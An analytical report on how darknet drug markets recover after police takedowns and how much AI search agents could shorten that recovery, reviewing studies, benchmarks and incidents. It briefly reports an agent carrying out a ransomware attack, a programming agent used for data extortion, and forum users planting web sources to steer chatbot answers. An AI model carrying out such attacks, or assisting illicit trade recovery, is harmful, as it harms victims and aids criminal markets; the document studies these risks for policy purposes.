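Some or all of the 89 vendors with no traceable history may have been real newcomers. In *Get Rich or Keep Tryin'*, Booij, Verburgh and colleagues (2021) traced 2,925 vendor careers between 2011 and 2015 and found that about 80 percent lasted only four months on average and produced few sales. A trade with that much turnover always has many beginners. Van Wegberg and Verburgh do not report how many untraceable vendors joined Dream Market in an ordinary month, so we cannot tell whether 89 in two months was unusual. News coverage could also have attracted beginners. Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite the sociologist Isak Ladegaard, whose work links media attention after the two Silk Road takedowns to higher sales.

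On the other hand, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that fewer new vendors signed up each week after Operation Onymous in 2014. It would be odd for more beginners to join just after police revealed that they had been running a market. The 89 vendors were probably a mixture of beginners and old vendors under new identities. Sales records might have helped separate the two groups, since experienced vendors would probably sell more from the start, but the Dream Market study did not include sales.

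Hansa's small size explains much of why so few vendors moved from there to Dream Market. Cuevas and Christin's data include 1,309 vendors and $13.1 million in sales on Hansa, compared with 6,101 vendors and $219 million on AlphaBay. The 2 percent from Hansa also leaves out vendors who had used both markets. With them included, about 22 of the 220 vendors had sold on Hansa and about 128 on AlphaBay. If Hansa's vendors had joined Dream Market at the same rate as AlphaBay's, about 27 would have done so.

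A difference of five could easily be chance. The comparison is rough, because the totals cover everyone who sold on each market during the years of data, and some vendors who used both may have joined Dream Market before Hansa closed. Even so, the comparison shows that the 2 percent is weak evidence that Hansa's vendors behaved differently. The levelling-off after 22 July is no stronger if it depends on the about four vendors who came only from Hansa.

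The missing second wave is harder to explain by size. Many AlphaBay users had just moved to Hansa, and when it closed they needed another market for the second time in about two weeks. Some of the vendors among them should have appeared on Dream Market under their old names in late July, but few did. This fits with vendors hiding their identities, though they may also have been waiting or already had Dream Market accounts. Grams may also have missed the accounts they had just opened on Hansa, in which case any who moved to Dream Market would have been counted as coming only from AlphaBay.

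The study also covered only the six weeks after Hansa's closure, which was too short to show what happened to vendors who waited or started over. Evolution's vendors needed about twice that long to rebuild their ratings. Nobody can repeat the analysis in the same way now that Grams is gone. At least one group did move from Hansa to Dream Market. Dutch police later arrested four people they suspected of running the group and sending tens of thousands of drug parcels around the world, DutchNews.nl (2018) reported.

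It is also uncertain how much more disruptive Hansa was than earlier takedowns. Van Wegberg and Verburgh assume that vendors usually move under the same name after an ordinary takedown, but Décary-Hétu and Giommoni could recognise only 8 percent of the displaced vendors after Operation Onymous. The two studies can't be compared directly, because the Onymous study followed old vendors forward and the Hansa study traced new accounts back. Still, many vendors' names had disappeared after an earlier takedown in which police did not secretly run a market.

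AlphaBay is an imperfect comparison too, because police confirmed both operations on the same day, and vendors from both markets learned then that police had seized their market's servers. The change in late July could be a response to that announcement, to losing two markets in a row or to the secret operation itself, and the data cannot separate the three. Total trade recovered within about six months at most, so most of the demand evidently moved to other vendors or to the same ones under new names.

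## What must happen before displaced vendors can trade again?

Before sales return to normal, a vendor whose market has closed must learn why it closed, find another market, check that the new one is neither fake nor run by police, prove that they are the same vendor as before, list their goods again and win back their buyers. A better search tool could shorten the steps that require only information, but it cannot supply the trust or drugs that the other steps depend on. In past closures, vendors usually found another market within days, but they took longer to learn whether it was safe and longer still to rebuild a reputation there.

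| Step | What it mainly needs | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Learning why the market closed | Information | 15 days until police confirmed the AlphaBay takedown; the same day for Archetyp |
| Finding another market | Information | Hours to days |
| Checking that it is neither fake nor run by police | Information that outsiders often cannot get, and trust in the operators | Up to four weeks on Hansa, until police revealed that they were running it |
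| Proving one's old identity | A PGP key, and buyers who trust it | Not measured; probably short for a vendor who kept the key |
| Listing goods again | Physical supply, and a market that stays online | Not measured |
| Winning buyers back | Trust, and enough stock to fill orders | About three months to regain ratings after Evolution's exit scam |

These steps can overlap, and some vendors complete most of them before their market closes by opening accounts on several markets at once. Buyers also need to know what happened and where to go next, but they have less to do because they have no goods to list and usually no reputation to restore.

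### Archetyp, June 2025

The best recent example is the takedown of Archetyp. Fares followed its aftermath through forums and other open sources for the Global Initiative's account.

For several weeks before the takedown, users repeatedly saw maintenance messages and links that failed to load, and moderators gave no explanation. Some users suspected a police operation and others an exit scam. On 16 June 2025 a police banner replaced the home page, showing that police were responsible, but users still did not know whom they had identified. German police had published a video of the operation that included moderators' usernames, and users studied it to work out who had been arrested and how exposed they were themselves.

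Within hours, vendors were posting proof of their identity on forums and telling buyers that business would continue. Many began moving to Abacus and one other market. Archetyp may have prepared them for the move. It had encouraged vendors from markets that had closed earlier to post messages signed with their old PGP keys, so many vendors and buyers already knew the routine.

Fares judges that all this happened faster and on a larger scale than after earlier closures, but gives no counts of vendors or sales. The "hours" refer to how long vendors took to reappear and contact buyers, and vendors may have needed days or weeks more to sell as much as before.

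Finding a new market was therefore quick, as ElBahrawy and colleagues had found for earlier closures, but checking whether it could be trusted was much harder. Within 48 hours, scammers had launched fake successors with names such as "Archetyp V2", and others were posing as well-known vendors. Abacus could not handle the new arrivals, and outages made users distrust it even before its apparent exit scam a few weeks later.

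A fake successor is a fraud from its first day, so users can learn about it from earlier victims, and faster information would save some of them money. Abacus, however, was a real, established market. If its operators decided to leave only after the newcomers arrived, no check made in June could have revealed their plan. The newcomers probably brought more money into escrow, which may have made leaving more attractive, but nobody outside Abacus knows whether that was why the operators left.

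A market that police have taken over, like Hansa, is even harder to recognise. Vendors who suspect a takeover can wait, sell small amounts or rely on other people's judgement, but they cannot look up whether police control the market.

Fear of police also discouraged vendors from proving their old identities. While some vendors were posting signed proofs, many posts on the forum Dread advised closing accounts and setting up new identities. A vendor who followed that advice lost the benefit of a signed proof, as some vendors seem to have done after Hansa.

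Relisting their goods was probably a small job for most vendors. Archetyp had more than 17,000 listings and about 3,200 vendors, or roughly five listings per vendor. Vendors also kept their stock after the takedown unless police arrested them. But a new listing brings in no orders while the market is offline, so the outages on Abacus would have delayed even vendors who had done everything else.

### How vendors choose the next market

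Many vendors seem to move between markets along routes that other vendors have already taken. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* (Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues, 2022) tracked 979 vendor names across 17 markets for about 12 weeks, from November 2020 to February 2021. The vendors sold forged documents, bank and card details, counterfeit money and tools for stealing data. Police seized DarkMarket, one of the largest markets, on 11 January, midway through the study period.

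For each pair of markets, the researchers counted the vendors who had been selling on one and then began selling on the other. They then used a statistical model to find what predicted these moves in the month before the seizure and the month after it. In both months, vendors moved most between markets that had exchanged many vendors in the previous four weeks, even after accounting for each market's number of vendors and price changes. Vendors used 95 of the 272 possible routes between markets before the seizure and 122 after it.

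Ouellet and colleagues suggest that vendors treat their peers' moves as an endorsement. A market that many known vendors have joined is less likely to be a scam, and if those vendors are still selling, that suggests police have not arrested them. After the seizure, the estimated effect of vendors' earlier moves fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.34 on the model's scale, although the researchers had expected vendors to rely on this signal more when the risk was greater. They describe the pattern as stable, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the drop could be chance.

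The data do not prove that vendors copy each other. A market with low fees or many fraud customers would attract vendors in both months even if each vendor decided alone. The counts also include vendors who added a second market without leaving the first, and the researchers' software failed to collect all of DarkMarket's listings in the three weeks before the seizure. Still, if vendors do follow their peers, they get both a destination and some reassurance about it, and have little need for a search tool. That reassurance can be false, since vendors who followed the crowd from AlphaBay in 2017 or from Archetyp in 2025 could easily have ended up on Hansa or Abacus.

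Some vendors do not need to choose. The same researchers asked 360 vendors for interviews and got one full interview and one partial one. One vendor had "plenty of backup storefronts already active" and expected customers to find them there. The other said that nearly every market had waived its vendor fee after one leading market accepted them. Two vendors are too few to represent the trade, but their accounts fit Décary-Hétu and Giommoni's finding that, after Operation Onymous, vendors who already had an account on a surviving market were far more likely to keep selling under a recognisable name.

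Police action may have made it easier for vendors to move to other markets. Ouellet and colleagues cite the sociologist Isak Ladegaard, who found that after one major police operation, many markets adopted ways to confirm vendors' identities and more directories of active markets appeared. By the time Archetyp closed, vendors were using methods that earlier takedowns had encouraged.

### Why buyers matter more than sellers

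Trade can recover without its old vendors if the buyers stay. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2023) analysed 40 million Bitcoin transactions involving 31 markets between 2011 and 2021. Bitcoin records do not identify buyers or sellers, so the researchers classified users by their payments. To count as a seller, a user had to receive at least $100 and at least three times as much as they sent, among other conditions.

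After police closed AlphaBay and Hansa in July 2017, the numbers of buyers and sellers both fell. The number of buyers fell less and quickly returned to its earlier level, and more buyers began using several markets at once. The number of sellers active on several markets fell by 97 percent and stayed low through February 2021, when the data end. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues conclude that buyers, more than sellers, make the trade resilient.

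The 97 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the study of DarkMarket, which found vendors moving between nearly all of the 17 markets. Its data overlap with the last few months of the Bitcoin records. The two studies cover different goods, which may explain part of the conflict, but they also identify vendors differently. The DarkMarket study matches usernames, while the other matches Bitcoin addresses. A vendor who started using a separate Bitcoin wallet for each market after Hansa, or switched to Monero, would disappear from the count of sellers on several markets while still selling on all of them. Buyers probably had less reason to take such precautions, so the Bitcoin data may exaggerate the difference between vendors and buyers.

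The main conclusion is still plausible, because a seller needs stock and a reputation to start again and a buyer needs neither. Information is also a larger part of what buyers need, so a better search tool might shorten their delay more than the vendors'. But in the same data, 5 percent of buyers sent 92 percent of the money. Each of them had sent more than $23,000, so some were probably buying to resell. People who spend that much are likely to have regular suppliers and other ways to reach them, so they would probably need a search tool less than occasional buyers do.

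One simulation suggests that buyers may buy less when they lose information they use to judge vendors. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) used 16,847 drug sales between 7,126 buyers and 169 vendors on Silk Road 3.1 to estimate how buyers chose vendors. They then had simulated buyers choose by the same rules after various kinds of disruption. When they reduced every vendor's accumulated ratings by 20 percent, sales fell by about 13 percent and the number of buyers who bought nothing rose by about 20 percent. Buyers with few existing vendors were the most likely to stop buying.

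Duxbury and Haynie conclude that buyers become more cautious after a disruption, buying less often and only from vendors with good reputations. However, their simulated buyers followed fixed rules, so the simulation shows how people with the same preferences respond to worse ratings, not whether fear changes how they choose. The effect on sales was also not statistically significant when the researchers averaged it over four rating cuts ranging from 20 to 80 percent. Closing a market differs from all four cuts because it removes the market's ratings completely but leaves vendors free to use the same names elsewhere.

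### Replacing people who are arrested

The six steps apply only if the vendor still has goods to sell. If police arrest a supplier or someone else with a necessary skill, the network must replace that person first. Researchers have simulated such replacements in Dutch criminal networks, which work offline and depend more on personal contact than darknet markets do.

Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) simulated the repair of a cannabis-growing network in *The relative ineffectiveness of criminal network disruption*. According to Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), they reconstructed the network from police intelligence and arrest records for 2008–2012 and gave each person a role in production. Many people could fill some of the roles, but few could fill others, such as the coordinator, the owner of a shop for growing equipment and the specialist who tampers with the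 electricity supply.

The simulation then removed people in five different ways. Two targeted people in influential positions, two targeted people with valuable skills or roles, and one picked people at random. After each removal, the network found a replacement by one of three rules:

- **Number of ties:** people with more contacts in the network were more likely replacements.
- **Social distance:** people separated from the missing person's associates by fewer acquaintances were more likely replacements.
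- **Random choice:** position in the network made no difference.

The rules reflect different assumptions about information and trust. Choosing by number of ties makes sense if well-connected people are easier to find or have better reputations. Choosing by social distance makes sense if criminals trust only people their own contacts can vouch for. Choosing at random assumes a stranger is no worse than a friend of a friend. A search tool could make strangers easier to find, but it would change who gets the job only if the network's members were also willing to trust them.

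In the simulation, none of the five kinds of removal broke up the network, and some made it more efficient. Public Safety Canada says the likely reason is that the network had been inefficient and the loss forced it to reorganise. Over time, though, repeated replacement made the network more visible to police. The results cannot be used to estimate recovery time, because simulated replacements do not have to spend weeks learning a job, finding premises or earning suppliers' trust.

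van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, built a newer model without a fixed replacement rule, using Dutch police data on 295 people. Each simulated person decides whether to take part in crime and whom to work with. Working with people in complementary roles brings a profit, but more connections also make a person more visible to police. Many simulated networks returned to their earlier state after police arrested or recruited some of their members. In others, crime rose even though the network had fewer connections and would have been harder to observe. University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes some networks as only temporarily more active after police action.

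In this model, people can form new connections after the police action only with their contacts and their contacts' contacts. Van Elteren and colleagues chose this limit to represent criminals' greater caution after police intervene. If it is realistic, offline networks stop considering strangers just when they need replacements, so a tool for finding strangers would help them little. But the researchers did not test whether real networks behave this way.

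Darknet markets may work differently. After the DarkMarket seizure, vendors formed more connections between markets. Ouellet and colleagues contrast this with offline networks, which tend to fragment under pressure, and suggest that anonymity explains the difference. A darknet vendor can join another market without revealing their real name, whereas taking on the wrong partner may expose a drug grower to the police.

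### What earlier search tools did

The search engine Grams opened in April 2014. Reason (2014) reported that its anonymous creator built the site in two weeks because people on forums were constantly asking which market sold a product and which vendors were reliable. Grams gave each vendor a profile that combined their accounts, PGP keys and recent reviews, so buyers could check a displaced vendor's record on other markets.

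DeepDotWeb, a news site that US authorities seized in 2019, also reviewed markets and listed where to find them. It helped users learn why a market had closed and what the alternatives were. But some markets paid its operators commissions for referring customers, which gave the operators a reason to recommend those markets. According to Fares, displaced Archetyp users went first to Dread, a discussion forum that grew after Reddit banned its main darknet market forums in 2018.

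These services were better at finding markets than at checking them. Grams and DeepDotWeb were both available in July 2017, but they did not keep AlphaBay's users away from Hansa. Reviews on Grams could show whether a vendor had delivered in the past, but not who controlled the market's server.

The best evidence on how search affects darknet sales also comes from Grams. In *How Search Engine Impacts Market Structure*, Lu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared five markets that Grams covered with five that it did not, from December 2013 to October 2014. They used the number of reviews as a measure of sales. Their difference-in-differences design took the change in sales on the covered markets after Grams opened and subtracted the change on the other markets over the same months. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in demand.

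To make the groups more alike, the researchers matched vendors by their earlier sales and experience, which left 166 on covered markets and 92 on the others. They estimated that Grams increased a covered vendor's weekly transactions by about 88 percent. The estimated gain was about 164 percent for vendors whose earlier sales had been above the median and about 39 percent for the rest. Price changes did not differ between the two groups. The larger vendors gained most in riskier drugs and popular product categories, and Lu and colleagues infer that search directed buyers towards vendors who seemed trustworthy and had a wide range of goods.

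Before Grams opened, sales by the two groups of vendors had followed similar trends. Randomly assigning the "covered" label 10,000 times produced an average effect close to zero. Sales on the uncovered markets showed no significant drop, so the gain was probably not just trade taken from them.

Even so, 88 percent is probably too high, or at least much less certain than it looks. The uncovered markets averaged about 290 transactions a week, while the study's totals imply about 6,500 for the covered ones, more than 20 times as many. Markets of such different sizes may grow at different rates for reasons unrelated to search, even when individual vendors look similar. Soska and Christin's data also show total sales falling after the theft on Silk Road 2.0 until April 2014, so Grams opened just as the trade was about to recover. If that recovery took place mainly on the large markets, the estimate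 would include growth that Grams did not cause.

The study's estimates for whole markets point to the same problem. They imply, without allowing for each market's own growth trend, that Grams multiplied a covered market's transactions by more than eight. A search engine is unlikely to have had so large an effect. The estimates for individual vendors do allow for these trends and are more believable, but they treat vendors as separate cases even though Grams covered or left out whole markets. With only ten markets, the true margin of error is probably wider than the published one.

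The percentage also needs careful interpretation because the data contain many zeros. The average matched vendor had sales in fewer than five of the 17 weeks before Grams opened. The model uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm. Researchers usually add a small number to every value to avoid this problem, but the resulting percentage then depends partly on the number they add.

The study also leaves out the data most relevant to recovery. Lu and colleagues ended their data on 31 October 2014, a few days before Operation Onymous, to keep the operation from distorting their results. They also dropped vendors with accounts on both covered and uncovered markets. Their estimate therefore describes buyers choosing among open markets and does not directly measure how much search helps after a takedown.

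The pattern of gains may still carry over. If search mainly helps vendors with a visible record, it should speed recovery most for established vendors who keep their names and keys, and least for those who hide their past from police. But search tools also make the dominant vendors easier for police to target, according to *The Dark Side of Discovery*, a National University of Singapore feature on the research.

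## Which of these steps can AI search agents do today?

AI search agents can probably do most of the reading in the first two steps, learning why a market closed and finding another one. They can also write the listings and messages that the last two steps require. They are much weaker at checking whether a market is trustworthy. Vendors don't need an agent to prove an old identity, because they can do it with ordinary encryption software. Nobody appears to have published a test of an agent on any of the six steps, so these judgements are based on how agents perform on similar lawful tasks.

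| Step | Comparable lawful task | Likely ability today |
|---|---|---|
| Learning why the market closed | Comparing news reports and forum posts that conflict | Good once a reliable statement exists, poor before then |
| Finding another market | Finding obscure facts across many web pages | Good for anything on the public web |
| Checking that it is neither fake nor run by police | Judging sources that someone may have planted | Weak, and no help where the facts are secret |
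| Proving one's old identity | Signing a message | Ordinary software already does this |
| Listing goods again | Writing product descriptions and filling in forms | Good at the writing, less reliable at long computer tasks |
| Winning buyers back | Answering customers' messages | Fluent, but buyers may distrust the result |

### What search benchmarks measure

BrowseComp is a widely used test of an agent's ability to find obscure facts. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, it has 1,266 questions that no single search should answer. The score is the share of final answers that match a reference answer, regardless of whether the agent guessed or researched carefully.

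OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 91.5 percent on BrowseComp. Steel.dev's list of BrowseComp results gives 77.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025. Most of the gain came by April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro reached 90.1 percent. The leading models have since stayed within a few points of each other, so BrowseComp has become a poor guide to whether agents are still improving at search.

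Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, have almost caught up on this test. Kimi K3 scored 91.2 percent in July, and AREX-2, about a hundredth of its size, scored 84.0 percent in September.

BrowseComp scores also depend on the search engine the model uses. OpenRouter kept the model fixed and changed the search engine, the format of the requests and the amount of searching allowed. Its best combination in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching, scored 89.0 percent. Steel.dev lists 90.8 percent for the same model in its developer's own test, so a commercial search service came within two points. An agent looking for darknet markets could not rely on ordinary search engines, because they do not index those markets. High BrowseComp scores are therefore evidence about how well agents can find public discussion of the markets,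 but provide little evidence about how well they can search the markets themselves.

BrowseComp omits much of what makes a closure confusing, even when the discussion is public. Its questions have published answers, but for 15 days after AlphaBay closed, no public source could confirm the reason. The correct conclusion was that nobody outside the police knew, and a test that compares answers with a reference does not reward saying so. BrowseComp's answers are also fixed, and few people would have a motive to falsify them. After a takedown, the best answer may change within a day, and scammers profit from wrong ones.

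A high score does not show uplift either, because showing uplift requires comparing people who have an agent with people who have only a search engine and a forum.

### Learning what happened and where to go

An agent would have helped little with the first step in either of the best-documented closures. In early July 2017, it could have collected the competing theories about AlphaBay's disappearance but could not have determined which was correct. Archetyp's users knew from the first day that police were responsible, so an agent could only have saved them some time by gathering details police had published in various places.

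Much of the useful information is in forum posts, which are harder to interpret than news reports. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for discussions of AI-assisted programming in 97,895 cybercrime forum threads that mentioned AI. They used an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to sort the threads into categories.

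About 80 percent of the threads the model picked out were relevant, but it nearly always chose the wrong category for what the users were saying, such as whether AI had changed the way they worked. A larger or newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. AREX-2, with 27 billion parameters, is only slightly larger, and its BrowseComp score suggests that small models can now do fairly demanding research.

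Hughes and colleagues also found that the threads the model selected gave a misleading picture of the forums, a problem that a better model might not fix. Compared with random samples of the same forums, the selected threads over-represented the topic the researchers had asked about and left out more common uses of AI. The researchers conclude that such tools mostly return what the user already knows to ask for. Someone who asks an agent where Archetyp's vendors have gone could get an accurate, sourced answer and never learn that the new market's users are complaining about withdrawals. A person reading the forum would probably come across those complaints by accident.

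The second step, finding another market, is closer to what BrowseComp tests. An agent could list the markets that forum users and news sites mention and note which come up most often. But displaced users have usually found a new one so quickly that even a very good agent could save them only a little time.

Agents may be more useful for keeping watch after the move. A vendor on Abacus in June 2025 had reason to check outage reports every day, and an agent can repeat a search on a schedule and summarise what has changed. Some consumer products already work without a new request each time. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots, personal agents for subscribers paying $20 a month, can browse the web proactively. Simple software has long alerted people when a page changes or a site goes down, so an agent would add an interpretation of the change. It is uncertain how reliably agents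 do this over several weeks, and BrowseComp does not test it.

### Checking a market when sources may be planted

Agents are least dependable when they have to judge whether their own answer is good enough. The best recent evidence comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), in which the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch AI graded the models by the standards it applies to people, and the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

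A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of both. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. On research tasks, models tended to rely on their first attempt, had trouble picking out the main findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

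These percentages measure how much of a grading scheme the work satisfied, so they are not comparable with BrowseComp scores. They do suggest that current models find it easier to find a fact than to judge a piece of research. According to Hong and colleagues, benchmarks can make AI look more capable than it is at real work because they often compare a model with earlier models instead of with people, they often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

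Relying on a first search is especially risky in the days after a takedown. Fake successors to Archetyp appeared within 48 hours, while reliable information was scarce. An agent that searched for the market's name then could have found a fake successor's convincing announcement and stopped. A second search might have found a warning from someone the fake site had cheated.

More searching does not always help, because sources that agree may have the same author. Suppose three people recommend a market, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their opinions are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. But if one scammer wrote all three recommendations, their agreement adds no evidence. An agent has to work out who wrote each page and what the writer stood to gain, which is hard when everyone is anonymous.

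Hughes and colleagues found users of cybercrime forums sharing early attempts to get chatbots to mention a particular company or service. One user claimed to own more than 30 percent of the sources a chatbot used to answer questions on a niche topic, but said this had not yet brought in visitors. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the fake accounts and low-quality websites these users run for other purposes could also mislead chatbots.

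These examples concern ordinary marketing, so they are not evidence that anyone has done the same for a darknet market. But a new market may be an easier target than an established brand. Few honest pages about it exist in its first days, so a few planted ones could make up most of what an agent finds. Planted pages could also mislead more people than a false forum post, because forum members can see and dispute the post, while users who each ask an agent in private may all get the same wrong answer without seeing anyone dispute it.

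An agent might still do better than a frightened person in a hurry, because it can read hundreds of complaints and has no money stuck in escrow to bias its judgement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is three times less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misstate what it can do, but that doesn't show whether it is better at recognising false claims on web pages.

Better checking of public sources would not have exposed Hansa or Abacus, however, and a careful agent would probably have recommended both.

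### Proving an identity, listing goods and selling

A vendor who still has their PGP key can sign a message in moments with ordinary software. An agent could post the signed message in more places, but it could not make the signature more convincing. If the vendor has lost the key, or stopped using it for fear of police, an agent has no old identity to prove.

Current models can easily write the new listings. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and follow an existing template, tasks that resemble a shop's routine work. But vendors on Archetyp averaged only about five listings, so automating this step would have saved them little work.

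Results are weaker when a model has to complete a long task on a computer. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test gives partial credit, so the share of tasks Astra fully completed may be lower than its score. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, Sol scored 18.1 percent and Astra scored 41.4 percent. Despite this fast progress, a vendor would still have to check the results, and with so few listings, that could take about as long as doing the job by hand.

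Agents can also spend money. According to Fortune, Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. This is good evidence that agents can order from ordinary shops, but weaker evidence that they can buy on darknet markets, where buyers pay in cryptocurrency through escrow and cannot ask a bank to reverse a mistake. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra waits for the user's input on consequential decisions, so a careful user would probably still approve each payment. Developers' safeguards are another obstacle, and a person still has to pack and post the drugs.

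Automated selling could help some traders keep trading after a closure without searching. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports on a talk by Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon, whose team studied the sale of AI tools for cybercrime. Sellers used bots on the messaging app Telegram to take orders, answer customers and track deliveries, and Kaiser called them "unmanned storefronts". The sellers also used websites and forums, so customers could still reach them if one channel closed.

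The sellers Kaiser describes deal in software and stolen accounts, which a bot can deliver in seconds. A drug vendor could automate only the conversation with buyers. The bots need not involve much AI, since simple programs have taken orders for years. Kaiser's sellers protect themselves by setting up other channels before any close, just as some darknet vendors keep accounts on several markets. An agent might make that preparation easier, but that is different from speeding up a search after a takedown.

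### How much AI the trade uses so far

Published evidence suggests that by mid-2026 drug vendors had been slow to adopt AI and used it mostly for marketing. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) scores four kinds of crime involving cryptocurrency from 0 to 100, based on how common AI use is, how many stages of the crime it reaches and how advanced it is. The four together scored 54, up from about 28 in 2024, but the drug trade was still in the lowest of three bands.

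TRM Labs found darknet vendors using AI for product photographs, listings and logos. It says vendors could plausibly also be using AI to manage orders, set prices or buy supplies, but it could not confirm this. One darknet search service has added image generation and an AI chat assistant, which is the closest thing in the index to an AI search agent for these markets. TRM Labs does not report that the assistant can compare markets or act for the user, and does not say how many people use it.

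The scores rest partly on expert judgement, because AI use often leaves no countable trace. TRM Labs sells software to investigators and might be expected to emphasise the threat from AI, so its low rating for the drug trade is more believable. But TRM Labs would have no way to detect a vendor privately using an agent to read forums, so the rating is better evidence of how much vendors use AI for marketing than of how much they use it for search.

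More recent evidence suggests wider use. Open Measures' *Increased AI Usage in Dark Web Markets*, published on 4 December 2026, reports that sellers of illegal and grey-market goods have used AI to automate their operations. Open Measures, which monitors online platforms, collected a year of posts from the forum Dread, where the busiest boards each had between 14,000 and 34,000 posts. Its findings may differ from TRM Labs' because AI use has grown since August. They may also differ because Open Measures covers a broader range of sellers and "automate" could mean anything from drafting advertisements to handling orders.

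Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of agents in cybercrime forum posts up to December 2025. They found almost no discussion of using agents for the logistics of crime, such as setting up servers or cashing out, and no one selling such services. They would have expected guides or a market to appear if many people were using agents this way, but they acknowledge that established groups may use agents without discussing it in public. The posts also predate GPT-6 Astra and the other agents of 2026, so the finding may be out of date.

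In July 2026, the security company Sysdig disclosed what it called the first ransomware attack run entirely by an agent. According to TRM Labs, the agent broke into the victim's systems, stole passwords and encrypted the data without human direction. But the victim had no reliable way to pay, because nobody had arranged the payment and negotiation that such attacks usually include. The agent did the technical work but not the business work, and business work is most of what a displaced drug vendor has to do to rebuild.

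None of these cases involves a vendor or buyer using an agent to recover from a takedown. The incidents TRM Labs takes from AI developers' reports also concern other crimes. In one, Anthropic found that someone had used its programming agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for it. Recovery is also easier to overlook than extortion, because victims report extortion. A vendor who asks an agent for news about a closed market may look much like a journalist or a curious reader.

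### How AI affects buyers' trust

AI could slow the last step by putting off some buyers. TRM Labs reports that darknet buyers tell each other to avoid markets that look AI-generated, because they assume the operators do not understand security. This assumption is reasonable, since users depend on a market's code to protect their money and identities, and an operator who could not have written the code may not notice its flaws.

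Photographs have become less useful as evidence for a similar reason. Buyers on one forum accused a vendor of posting AI-generated pictures that did not match the drugs that arrived, and some now warn that a photograph no longer proves a vendor has the goods. Photographs were never strong proof, since a vendor could copy someone else's, but they were some of the only evidence a vendor without ratings could offer. Vendors need such evidence more than usual when they have just moved to a new market.

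Open Measures also reports that AI has made some potential buyers on Dread hesitate. Posts like these show that the distrust exists, but not how common it is or whether it reduces sales, since people often keep buying products they complain about online. To measure the effect on sales, a researcher would have to compare similar vendors who did and did not appear to use AI.

Some cybercrime forum members share drug buyers' dislike of AI-written text. Hughes and colleagues found them complaining about long AI-written posts that people published to build a reputation. One wrote that forums were for human interaction and that AI replies defeated their purpose. This dislike could hurt a vendor who relies on an agent to contact old customers. After Archetyp closed, impostors posed as well-known vendors, so a fluent but generic message could make a real vendor look like an impostor.

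If pictures and well-written messages become too easy to fake, buyers are likely to rely more on evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as an old PGP key or a long record of completed sales. Widespread use of AI might therefore help established vendors who keep their identities and make it harder for everyone else to start again.

### Whether newcomers or experienced traders gain more

AI search agents are most likely to have a large effect on newcomers who lack contacts. An experienced vendor knows which forums to read and whose opinion to trust, but a recent customer of a closed market may know only that the site no longer loads. An agent could explain what happened, define unfamiliar terms and summarise a discussion that would take hours to read. Small traders have the most room to improve, since most of the users who disappeared after past closures had traded little.

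In programming, by contrast, Hughes and colleagues found that AI helped mainly people who already had skills. Beginners gained little because ready-made scripts already worked better for them than code they asked a chatbot to write. Forum guides and lists of markets may serve the same purpose for a displaced buyer. An agent also would not replace the friendships and sense of belonging that newcomers to cybercrime found on forums and valued as much as the technical knowledge.

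Programming is an imperfect comparison because a beginner can run a script and see whether it works, while a buyer may learn that a market is fake only after losing money. Newcomers, who are most likely to need an agent's help, are therefore also least likely to notice when it is wrong. An experienced trader might recognise a fake successor market at once.

Experienced vendors have less to gain at the search stage, because many can already reach their buyers through forums or accounts on other markets. An agent could still save them work if they sell on several markets and have many customers to answer, but it would do so with or without a takedown. They would still have to wait for new ratings.

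The argument about newcomers is more convincing for buyers than for vendors, because a new vendor who finds a working market still has no ratings for an agent to show customers.

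## How much recovery time could faster search save?

Faster search would probably save a few days at most. That is a large part of a nine-day recovery but a very small part of one that takes months. Nobody has measured the saving, so any estimate has to come from a model with assumed inputs.

### The share of recovery spent searching

Suppose search takes up a share *f* of the recovery time and AI search agents make it *k* times faster. If the steps happen one after another, the new recovery time, as a fraction of the old one, is:

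(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster component speeds up a whole program.

In a 60-day recovery that includes two days of search, agents that search ten times faster would cut the search to about five hours and the recovery to 58.2 days, a saving of 3 percent. Even instant search would save only two days, because other steps take the remaining 58. The table repeats the calculation for recoveries of different lengths, always with two days of search. All the inputs are illustrative.

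| Recovery time | Share spent on search | Saving if search is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 22% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| 60 days | 3.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 180 days | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

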